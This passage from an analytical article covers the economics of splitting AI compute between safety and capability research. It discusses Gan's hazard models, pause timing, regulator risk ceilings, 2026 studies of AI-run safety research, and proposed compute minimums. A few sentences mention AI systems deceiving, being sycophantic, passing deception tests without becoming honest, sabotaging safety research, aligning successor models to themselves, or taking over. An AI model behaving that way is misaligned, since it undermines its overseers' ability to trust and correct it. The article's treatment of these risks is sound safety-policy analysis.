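where $g_P$, $g_K$ and $g_Q$ are the growth rates of the productivity of safety research, of total computing power and of the quality of AI services. With $\rho$ at 0.25 percent a month, $g_K$ at 11.6 percent and constant productivity, the ratio falls by at least 10 percent a month.

Gan traces the difference from the growth models to three assumptions:

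- The cap on lost services gives a unit of services the same weight at every date. As chips multiply and models improve, each percentage point of computing power provides customers with more, so it becomes more costly to take away. In the growth models, the same sacrifice becomes less costly as people get richer.
- Danger ends with the transition. Late safety work has little left to protect, while in the growth models the danger can last for centuries.
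- Learning depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, rather than the amount. A 5 percent share teaches researchers as much in the first month as a year later, when it takes four times as many chips.

The assumption about shares is the hardest to accept, because researchers with four times as many chips can run more and larger experiments. If the part of learning that uses computing power rose with the square root of the amount, $g_K$ would drop out of the formula. The ratio would still tend to fall, but more slowly.

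Better AI systems could also make later safety work more productive. The AI Futures Project argues that time gained late in the transition is much more valuable, partly because smarter AI systems can help with alignment. In Gan's baseline, this productivity would have to more than triple over the 18 months before the ratio could start rising. That doesn't seem far-fetched, given that the share of research led by Claude rose from below 1 percent to 26 percent in half a year.

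In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out the best time for a single 12-month pause devoted to extra safety research. In the baseline, the best time is at the start. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of the early knowledge stops being useful for the strongest models, the best time moves to the tenth month. The pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start. Pausing too early therefore gives up only three percentage points in this example, but a laboratory that waits too long can't undo the risk it has already taken.

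### Promising both safety and speed

The companion paper is mainly about what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. For example, the regulator might promise that the combined hazard from three laboratories will never exceed 4.9 percent a month, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late.

Just running the final AI system without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard 57 times this ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. Even if all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the scenario's productivity, for a total of 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

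That minimum is too optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for developing the AI. Gan therefore considers a workable plan, in which the laboratory stops capability research for a year and puts all its computing power into safety. It then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled in that year, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest.

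This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any plan works. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. The cost over five years is only 13 percent of the value of services, because most of that value comes in the later years. But customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, and few laboratories could survive that long without revenue.

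With better evidence, customers would lose much less value under the promises. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, 7.5 months of safety research at the start would be enough. Customers would keep some services after that and lose about 4 percent of the five-year value, although they would still lose about half of the value in the first two years.

If productivity turns out lower than expected, a risk ceiling delays a laboratory by 25 months at half the assumed productivity and by 52 months at a quarter. With fixed shares of computing power, the dates stay the same but the risk is higher. If safety research achieves nothing, giving it 25 percent of computing power and capability research only 7.7 percent raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because the slower path adds state risk.

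### How useful AI labour is for safety

In Gan's model, AI systems speed up capability research as they improve, but the productivity of safety research stays constant in the baseline. Whether safety lags in this way depends on which parts of the work AI systems can do well, and the results of studies from 2026 are mixed.

AI systems do well when they can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

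AI models can also choose experiments efficiently. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The participants designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

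Judging which safety research is worth doing has proved harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be off by 10 points, but the gap between models and people is larger. The test measures only agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would work.

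Capability researchers usually have a score to improve, such as the share of programming tasks that a model completes, while safety researchers often have to decide what to measure first. Even then, a model could learn to pass a test for deception without becoming honest. AI labour therefore probably helps capability research more than safety research at present. Using AI for safety work also carries a specific danger, because a system with the wrong goals might sabotage the research or, as the AI Futures Project warns, align the next model to itself.

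### Where human researchers should go

If AI systems replace people more easily in capability research than in safety research, people should move towards safety research and AI labour towards capability research. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which economists also use to explain why countries specialise.

To put numbers on it, suppose a planner gives a 1 percent gain in capability research four times the weight of a 1 percent gain in safety research. Let $h$ be the percentage by which a field's output rises when it gets 1 percent more people. The best split of people is

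$$\frac{\text{people in safety}}{\text{people in capability}}=\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{h_{\text{safety}}}{h_{\text{capability}}}.$$

The same rule applies to AI labour, with $1-h$ in place of $h$. If people and AI labour matter equally in both fields, $h$ is 0.5 in each field, and safety gets 20 percent of the people and 20 percent of the AI labour.

If the total amount of AI labour grows tenfold, the effect on $h$ depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI labour can replace people. When the elasticity is above 1, people matter less as AI labour becomes plentiful, but when it is below 1 they matter more, because there are too few people to direct the AI systems. The table assumes an elasticity of 2 in capability research and 0.5 in safety research.

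| | People in safety | AI labour in safety | Capability research output | Safety research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Ten times the AI labour, same split | 20% | 20% | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Ten times the AI labour, best split | 46% | 9% | 4.4 | 3.1 |

If nobody changes fields, capability research speeds up far more than safety research. The best split raises the output of both fields, even though the planner values safety no more than before. If the elasticity were 2 in both fields, the planner would have no reason to change the 20 percent.

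Nobody has measured these elasticities, so the 46 percent is only an illustration. It is also based on the assumption that a capability researcher is equally good at safety research, which often won't be true at first. But the direction of the result depends only on the difference between the fields, and the 2026 studies provide some evidence of that difference.

The same reasoning applies within safety research. AI systems can run experiments and try to fix failures that someone has already defined, while people choose the problems, design the tests and check the results. Designing a good test is especially valuable because it turns a question of judgement into one AI systems can work on. This advice could soon be out of date if AI systems learn to judge proposals as well as experts do.

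### Proposed and actual safety shares

Laboratories publish very little about how they divide their computing power. The best available figure, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), covers a single week. Gan adds that Anthropic sorted the work into categories on a best-effort basis. If research took 73 percent of Anthropic's computing power, safety work would have used about 4 percent of the total, close to the 5 percent in Gan's scenario.

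A low share of computing power doesn't prove that a laboratory neglects safety. According to IT之家, Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model. The comparative-advantage example supports the same conclusion, since its best split puts 46 percent of people but only 9 percent of AI labour into safety. Publications are an even weaker guide. The forum post *how much of ai labs research is safety* finds a clear downward trend at Anthropic, but acknowledges that the capability side of the company may simply have become more vocal.

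The proposed minimums are much higher than 6 percent:

- The AI Futures Project suggests at least 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent while regulators learn how to enforce it.
- ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, would require 25 percent once models reach a certain score on a capability index, and more after that. The figure comes partly from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs, so it says little about what AI needs.
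- Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would limit capability research instead. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by about a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover.

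The total that a percentage refers to also matters. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. If a company's computing power doubled every six months, 20 percent of its 2023 stock would be less than 0.1 percent of its stock four years later.

Any minimum needs someone to check that it is met. Lifland (2026) proposes regular reports that outside auditors verify, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data.

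Auditors would still have to decide what counts as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would classify doubtful work as capability research, since laboratories could avoid the limit if capability research were mistaken for safety research. The AI Futures Project would make laboratories publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that labelled capability research as safety research would then fund all of it but share the benefit with its competitors.

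In Gan's model, this overlap matters more for choosing a fixed split than the productivity of safety research does. When safety work has no effect on capability, not knowing its productivity raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points in the cases Gan tests at the 11.5 percent cap. When each unit of safety computing power also improves capability a fifth as much as a unit spent directly on capability, failing to anticipate this raises the chance of catastrophe by up to 5.9 points. Customers then get better models sooner, which makes up for some of the services they lost, so the regulator could have asked for a larger safety share at the same cost.
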